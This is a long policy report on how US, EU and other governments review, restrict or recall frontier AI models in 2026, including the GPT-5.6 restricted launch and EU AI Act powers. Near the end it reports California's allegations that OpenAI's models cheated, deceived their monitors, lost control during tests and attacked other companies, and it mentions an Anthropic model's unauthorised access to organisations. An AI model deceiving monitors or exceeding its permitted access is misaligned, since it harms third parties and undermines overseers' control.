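On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the White House's request. No law required OpenAI to agree. The administration has since set up an officially voluntary review process for the most capable models, which critics call licensing in practice. The critics' description fits the GPT-5.6 launch, but whether it fits later releases is harder to judge because the government publishes neither the rules of the review nor its results.

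### Testing agreements with CAISI

The government routinely gets access to unreleased models through companies' agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release, but did not require anyone to publish the results. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

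Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure everything it can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It does not mention any developer changing or delaying a launch because of the results.

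Nothing in the announcement suggests that CAISI can stop a release. NIST describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". Cooperating with testers doesn't protect a developer from restrictions by other officials. Anthropic says the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but CAISI's parent department still restricted the model.

### The executive order of June 2

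In early May, the White House was reportedly considering requiring developers to get clearance for new models. Under a draft executive order described by Politico, the government would ask developers for access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. President Trump was due to sign it that month but postponed the signing. The version he signed on June 2 was narrower and cut the period to 30 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

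The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to prepare a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model would not qualify because it could help someone design a pathogen.

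Under the framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

A developer that followed every step in the order could hold back a finished model for well over a month, although press accounts often describe a review of up to 30 days before public release. The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before the public does.

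Officials may examine the model, but the order does not require the developer to wait for their verdict, obtain their approval or fix what they find. The section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

That clause only prevents officials from using this section of the order as their authority. It does not promise that the government will never block a model, and a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce claimed such a power under export-control law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a "stark contradiction" of the order. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but Commerce was relying on a different law, and its legal case was weak because of the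 export rules, not the order.

The administration probably could not have made the review compulsory by executive order alone. Just Security argues that it would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt without one. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not rely on it in court if officials kept a model longer than 30 days.

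According to the Congressional Research Service, the review could fail even if everyone acted in good faith, because a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might miss dangerous models, or 30 days might be too short to find the problems. Federal systems holding sensitive details of the strongest models would also be a target for foreign hackers.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

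OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director asked it to limit the launch while the administration worked out how to test new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the plan on June 24. According to The Information, he said that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. He wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). He added that OpenAI had told officials this was "not our preferred long term model".

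The preview began two days later with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in its public announcement than Altman had in his memo, saying only that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government" (OpenAI). Altman's memo is probably more accurate, because he was explaining to his own staff why customers had to wait.

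The preview covered all three versions of the model, which is hard to explain by hacking ability alone. Sol was the most powerful, but OpenAI said the mid-range version, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy. Officials may have asked OpenAI to hold back all three, or OpenAI may have preferred to launch them together.

OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). It followed the arrangement but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. On X, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day.

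Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and customers were using GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT by the time OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in later that month. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26, so the request delayed the launch by at least 12 days. Neither side appears to have published what officials tested during the delay or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether it made the model safer.

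### The framework finished in August

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by its deadline, but would not say what was in it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework, so the administration chose to keep the framework private.

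The next day officials went through the framework with a small group of companies. Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The table compares their description with the text of the order.

| Point | Order of June 2 | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks |
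| Who is involved | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices carry out the review |
| How long | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| The developer's own use | Not mentioned | Limits on staff access, secure storage and detailed access logs |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |

People briefed on the framework said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A broad reading of "national security risk" could extend the framework beyond hacking to dangers the order did not cover, and would give officials more discretion over which companies to approach.

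The limits on staff access could matter more than the review, because companies normally use new models internally for weeks or months before release, and outsiders rarely see how. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so the limits would apply late in development. The limits would probably not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

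Submitting a nearly finished model lets officials test something close to what customers will use, and the developer does not have to stop work on an early version. But a serious finding then comes when the launch is already planned and changes are expensive.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and says that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before publication is more valuable for these models. A voluntary American review could have covered American developers of open-weight models, though it would not have reached Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 in British tests.

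Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some of the exempt developers fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Others don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry also worried that the secrecy might discourage firms left out of the briefing from volunteering for review.

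The framework was still unpublished as of October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested several of the same models.

### Who has joined, and what has changed since

The companies at the August 4 meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan, who names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Their agreement does not show that any of them has submitted a model, and the administration does not appear to have published a list of participants or of models it has reviewed. GPT-5.6 is the only model publicly known to have gone through a similar process, and it did so before the framework was finished.

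Anthropic had less choice than the others about taking part in the voluntary review, because one of the promises it made to end the government-ordered export controls in June was to give officials early access.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised strong internal controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some were already doing parts of this.

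Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Under the reported terms, companies check themselves and officials have no say over a launch. However, according to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Trump calls it the "Super Intelligence Force", in line with his effort to rename AI. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

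The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability". David Sacks was co-chairing that council when he publicly defended the June order against Anthropic.

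In a second article, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, Gold (2026) writes that the task force is focusing on using current law to get companies to behave responsibly. That suggests the task force will look for powers agencies already have, as Commerce did in June, before asking Congress for new ones.

The testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official task is still to make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who run the offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

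By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the officials who ask for a delay also supervise the people who test the model, a developer has less reason to trust that the tests were independent. Testers also find it harder to report that a model is safe enough to release if their superiors want to restrict it.

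### Is this licensing in practice?

Critics with different politics argue that the government has in effect created a licensing system. The conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order established an involuntary licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that officials were creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The liberal Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created such a system but argues that the steps together did.

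The critics' argument depends on what a company expects to happen if it refuses. Anthropic refused to take down Fable 5 on June 12 and received a binding order the same day. Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. The critics' best evidence is Jeffrey Kessler's warning in July that BIS could limit a model's spread if developers did not follow the voluntary process. Kessler heads the bureau, so he could help carry out that threat.

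In response, the administration relies on the clause in the June order and continues to use the word "voluntary". On September 29 Trump also said he would "never stifle" the technology's growth. But the clause was already in force when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, and it did not prevent the restriction. The outcomes when companies went ahead without clear approval or refused a request are a better test of whether review is voluntary.

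| Case | What officials wanted | What the company did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Access for 111 organisations they had approved | Anthropic added about 50 more | Anthropic reportedly cut off one customer when officials asked |
| Fable 5 launch, June 9 | No objection to the date, according to Anthropic's side | Released on schedule | An export-control order three days later |
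| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Withdrawal within 90 minutes | Refused | The order came that afternoon |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | A launch limited to approved partners | Agreed | Officials had cleared a broad launch by July 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September | No known request | Told officials, delayed the model, then released it | No known government action |

No developer is known to have refused a request to hold back a model and then released it without consequences. But the table contains only one outright refusal, and that case was unusual because officials were reacting to a specific jailbreak and had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. They might have talked longer with Google or Microsoft.

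Astra is the best evidence against the critics, unless the government reviewed the model during the delay. In that case, it would be a second example supporting them. OpenAI decided on the delay itself, informed the administration, and released the model when it judged the safeguards good enough. The timing would still have allowed most of a 30-day review, because OpenAI published its warning three days after the framework briefing and released the model 27 days later. OpenAI's security measures during the delay also resembled what the framework reportedly requires, but its own safety policy called for strict security too, so the resemblance doesn't show that a review took place.

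OpenAI also had reasons other than fear to agree in June. It had been working with officials on the release, and a dispute could have taken longer than the 12-day delay. The company already gave vetted customers early access to its security models, so a short preview was not a big change. However, Altman's comments show that OpenAI would have launched to everyone if the government had not asked.

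Officials decided who could use GPT-5.6 and when the public could have it, which is the main power of a licensing authority. OpenAI lacked the protection that a formal system usually gives an applicant, such as a published standard, a written decision and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in a comment to Politico that PYMNTS quotes. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly criticizes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

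Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public might never find out if it did, because the partner list is private. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model for a limited time, but wants disclosure and court review when that happens.

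A developer could test how much of a request's force comes from law by refusing it and challenging any order that followed. It would have a good argument if the government again treated online access to a hosted model as an export. But the model might be offline while the court considered the case, and customers could move to a rival. When Anthropic was in that position in June, it negotiated with the government and stayed out of its customer's lawsuit.

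## Legal powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The US Commerce Department stretched export-control law to remove Anthropic's models because Congress has never passed a law for removing AI models. The European Union's AI Act does allow the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses, but it is not known to have made such a request yet. Elsewhere, officials mostly have to use privacy, consumer-protection or internet-content laws, which are poorly suited to dealing with security findings.

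### How the European Commission can act on a model

The AI Act separates general-purpose models, such as Claude Fable 5, from the AI systems that companies build on them, such as the Claude chat app. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the models. Its powers are widest over models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failures could harm people across the EU. The act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

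A case can start with a warning from outside experts. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a body of 60 independent specialists who advise the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Commission can also act without an alert.

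The European Commission's mildest power is to ask for documents. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it request the technical records that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they are complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.

If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself or have independent experts do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows tests to investigate a systemic risk. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows evaluators as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the weights. It also allows the Commission to make the developer turn off logging so that the company can't watch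 what the evaluators try.

The power to remove a model is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lists three kinds of measure.

| What the Commission may request | Condition in the text |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with duties on documentation, copyright and EU representation | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Steps to reduce a risk | The same, and an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
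| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |

The Commission has to evaluate a model before it asks the developer to reduce a risk, but the article doesn't require an evaluation before it asks for the model's removal, even though removal is the harshest measure. The Commission would probably want one anyway, because EU courts expect officials to choose the least burdensome measure that works, and a developer could argue that a new classifier would have been enough.

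Under the EU AI Act, withdrawing an AI system means stopping further supply, while recalling it includes disabling it for customers who already have it. The act defines the two terms only for systems, so their exact meaning for a model is unsettled. Recalling a hosted model presumably means cutting off existing customers as well as new ones. A recall could not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

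### Whether a developer can refuse

A developer that intentionally or negligently refuses to take one of these measures after a request under Article 93 can be fined under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum fine is the same as for an unreported incident, which for a large developer is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Such a request is therefore much closer to an order than the White House's request to OpenAI in June, which had no stated penalty.

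A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. The Commission calculates it from the previous financial year's turnover, so a company whose sales are growing quickly could earn the money back sooner. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount, but it doesn't give a daily rate or clearly create a power to impose them. A large developer could therefore afford to refuse to comply once, especially if it expected to win in court, but it would risk further fines and a long dispute with the regulator of one of its largest markets.

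The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure, but is not required to. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's June promises to the US government were not binding in this way.

Once the Commission is considering a fine, a developer gets additional formal protections, none of which Anthropic had in June. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer also receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file under strict conditions.

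The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer could also ask the EU courts to annul a Commission request to withdraw a model, arguing that the threat of a fine makes the request binding. Going to court does not normally suspend a Commission decision, so the developer would have to ask separately for a suspension during the case.

### Urgent orders

The July rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case that could lead to a fine, because three weeks is too long to wait if attackers are already using a model. These measures may include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The power took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

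The Commission has to show urgency, based on a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding, based on how the evidence looks at first sight, that someone has broken the act, so a dangerous model is not enough by itself. In a jailbreak case, the most likely breach would be of the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which applies to the most capable models.

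The rules do not describe a hearing before the Commission imposes an interim measure, and the developer gains the right to see the file only when the Commission issues its preliminary findings. The developer could invoke the general right to be heard under EU law, but the Commission might reply that there was no time for a hearing.

A developer could also argue that the Commission has no power to impose interim measures on models, a question no court has decided. The Commission's own July rules provide for these measures, but the act's articles on supervising models and fining their developers don't mention them. Those articles required the Commission to set out detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described an earlier draft of the rules as the procedure for using the act's enforcement powers. A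 developer might argue that blocking a model across the EU is more than procedure. The Commission's best reply is that the act already allows it to seek a model's withdrawal, so the July rules only make an existing power usable in an emergency.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Mills (2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to September 1. The office asked how developers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release.

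On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered a question about OpenAI's agents by saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The power is less direct than Regnier made it sound, because outside an urgent case the Commission asks the developer to recall the model and can fine it for refusing.

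In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed further information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that they concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Insufficient information is one of the grounds for evaluating a model under Article 92, so an evaluation could come next. No evaluation, fine, interim measure or request to withdraw a model is publicly known.

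*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a disagreement over whether these powers reach models still in testing. The Commission told Soares that developers must manage a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market. On that view, the powers might not reach the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

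Both could be right about different parts of the law. A developer may have a duty to control a model during training, but the Commission can't withdraw a model that isn't on the market. A request to reduce the risk would suit such a case better. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that regulators might require limits on a model's internet access until the developer fixed the problem. He also doubted how much a withdrawal would achieve, since the company could say it had shut the model down and moved on to another.

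The AI Office is small for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, told Soares that the office needed political backing, money and technical expertise to act immediately. The Commission also can't yet fully enforce the rules against models released before August 2, 2025, whose developers have until August 2027 to comply. That delay doesn't cover models released in 2026, such as Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

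### Powers over AI systems

National authorities supervise many of the products that companies build on a model, but they can't use the AI Act to withdraw the model itself. For example, a regulator in Spain might order a company to stop selling a recruitment tool that breaks the rules, but the model it runs on would stay available for all other uses.

An amending law changed this division on July 27, 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT and the Claude app, while a national authority generally oversees a tutoring app that another company builds on Claude. National authorities also remain responsible for some systems that the model's own developer provides, including those for critical infrastructure, courts,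 police and regulated products.

The AI Office has stronger powers over these systems than over the models inside them. It can inspect offices, order a company to correct a breach, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. Before withdrawing a system from a country's market, it must notify that country's authority. It must also give the company its preliminary findings before formally deciding that the company has broken the rules.

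For now, regulators have fewer rules to enforce with these tools. The act's strictest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical devices. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that most of those duties will start in December 2027 or August 2028. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact. Procedural rules for the AI Office's cases against systems were still in draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

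If a bypass lets Fable 5 write attack code, the relevant duty is to control systemic risk, which applies at the level of the model. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because someone can jailbreak it.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The best-known European orders against AI services came from a privacy regulator. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority can limit or ban the use of personal data. A ban makes it hard to operate a chatbot in that country, because the service can't legally process what its users type.

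| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Date of order | March 30, 2023 | January 30, 2025 |
| Ground | No clear legal basis for training on personal data, poor information for users, inaccurate answers about people, no age checks | An inadequate reply to questions about what data the company collected, why, and where it stored them |
| Duration | About four weeks | No announced end |
| Terms of return | Privacy notices, a way to object to training, correction or deletion of data, age checks | None published |

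Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued the ChatGPT order as an urgent measure without hearing OpenAI first. It had noted a recent security failure that leaked personal data, letting some users see the titles of other people's chats and some payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for everyone in Italy. On April 11 the Garante published a list of conditions, and on April 28 OpenAI restored the service after meeting the first of them. The company had until the end of September to introduce a full age-verification system.

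The published list made the dispute much easier to end because OpenAI knew what it had to change and by when, and outsiders could check most of the changes by opening the website. Anthropic had no such list in June 2026.

DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people could reportedly still reach the website. They could also use DeepSeek's open-weight models through other companies, because the order applied to DeepSeek's handling of data and not to the weights.

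Italy would now find it harder to repeat the ChatGPT order. In 2023 OpenAI had no European headquarters, so any national authority could act. OpenAI has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which makes Ireland's regulator the lead authority. Regulators in other countries can still take urgent measures on their own territory, but only for up to three months.

Privacy law would be of little use against most jailbreaks. A bypass that exposes other users' conversations clearly involves personal data, but one that gets a model to find a flaw in a web server usually doesn't, however dangerous the flaw.

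### What American states can stop

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53, but the law provides for a fine and doesn't mention taking the model down. A stricter California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have let the attorney general seek court orders. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Hochul.

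State attorneys general can ask a judge for more under older, general laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

One of Bonta's two theories is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by promising safety while it trained models that cheated, deceived their monitors and attacked other companies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are accurate, they would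 help the state show that OpenAI's public account was misleading without having to prove that the tests were reckless.

The other theory is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine covering conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. States have used it against polluters and makers of lead paint. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. A judge who agreed could order OpenAI to remove the danger, even though no statute describes how to test an AI agent safely.

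The state wants four things:

- orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance
- penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC
- repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly
- any profits that OpenAI made from the violations

If the court counted each of 80 incidents once per defendant, the penalties would come to only $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading message that reached a customer, which could make the total enormous for a product as popular as ChatGPT.

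The relief reported so far does not include withdrawing a model. The state objects mainly to how OpenAI develops and tests its models, so an order would more likely require isolated test environments and better monitoring. Those requirements could delay OpenAI's next model while GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. However, a judge could go further if the state showed that lesser measures would not remove the danger.

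OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had added (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI can fairly say that it published more about its incident than most developers do. But publishing more would not excuse a misleading statement, and a court can still regulate one company's conduct when its competitors behave similarly.

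The case may take years unless the two sides settle. In an emergency, a state can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order within days, but it must bring evidence. The judge would want to know what the bypass lets an attacker do, and might limit the order to users in California.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of that ban, but it can seek an order to stop the practice and ask a federal judge for an emergency injunction. It may therefore be better placed to restrict a product than to punish its maker.

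The FTC has used settlements to remove AI technology. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models built with customers' pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the company's system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. Everalbum had misled its customers and Rite Aid's shoppers had suffered harm, so the FTC could identify people each company had wronged.

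The FTC would find it harder to act over a newly discovered bypass. It would have to show that the developer had misled customers about its safeguards, or that the model was likely to cause substantial injury that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by the model's benefits. A developer that had warned of remaining jailbreaks, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, would have a good defence against the charge of misleading customers.

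The FTC's willingness to restrict AI also changes with its leadership. In 2024 it barred the company Rytr from offering a tool that wrote customer reviews, then cancelled the order a year later, saying it burdened innovation. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The FTC has not announced any restriction on their models.

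### Proposed bans in Congress

Some members of Congress want to outlaw certain AI systems without requiring proof that a particular model is unsafe. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

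Reason, a libertarian magazine, thinks those traits would cover AI that people already use, as its headline suggests. If so, the bill would remove far more than any takedown order has. If Congress narrowed the traits to abilities that no current model has, the bill would not address a jailbreak in an ordinary model. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Bills that the present Congress has not passed will expire when it ends in early January 2027.

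A more conventional bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Penalties of that size would be trivial for Anthropic or OpenAI unless the board could count many violations at once.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China has clearer powers than the United States to stop a service. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. If the provider refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked.

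In China, many chatbots must pass a security assessment and register before launch, so the government has a say much earlier. The rules mainly cover what a service tells the public, including political content. They don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. Local regulators have reportedly suspended small services, but there is no well-known case of China withdrawing a leading model over a jailbreak. A suspension would also do little to stop people from using a model whose weights are already published, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

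South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and the science ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A foreign developer would obey mainly to stay on good terms with the government.

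A request also worked in South Korea, where DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 after the privacy regulator recommended it. Existing users could keep using the app. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data.

The United Kingdom has no general law under which officials can withdraw a frontier model. The AI Security Institute tests models with developers' cooperation and can't order changes. The privacy regulator can restrict the use of personal data, and in 2023 it threatened to do so over Snapchat's My AI chatbot. It closed the case in 2024 after Snap improved its risk assessment. The media regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to block services that break the Online Safety Act, but Parliament wrote that law mainly for social media and search. The British hospitals and companies that reportedly lost access to Fable 5 in June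 depended on an American decision that their own government could not make or reverse.

### A narrow bypass three days after launch

The table shows the legal routes officials could consider in a hypothetical case. A company launches a hosted model, and within three days an outside tester finds a bypass that gets the model to explain some minor software flaws, which other public models can also find.

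| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Notice and hearing | Reach | Appeal | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request on a model | Necessary and appropriate | Commission | Optional dialogue; right to reply before a fine | EU | EU courts | No removal known |
| EU interim measure on a model | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Commission | No hearing specified | EU | EU courts | None known |
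| AI Act order on a system | Breach of the act's rules | AI Office or national authority | Usually before the decision | EU or one country | EU or national courts | None known against a leading chatbot |
| GDPR order | Apparent misuse of personal data | Privacy regulator | Can follow an urgent order | Usually one country | National courts | ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy |
| California court order | Unfair practice or public nuisance | State judge | Court hearing, with short emergency orders possible | The defendant, perhaps only within California | Higher state courts | OpenAI case pending |
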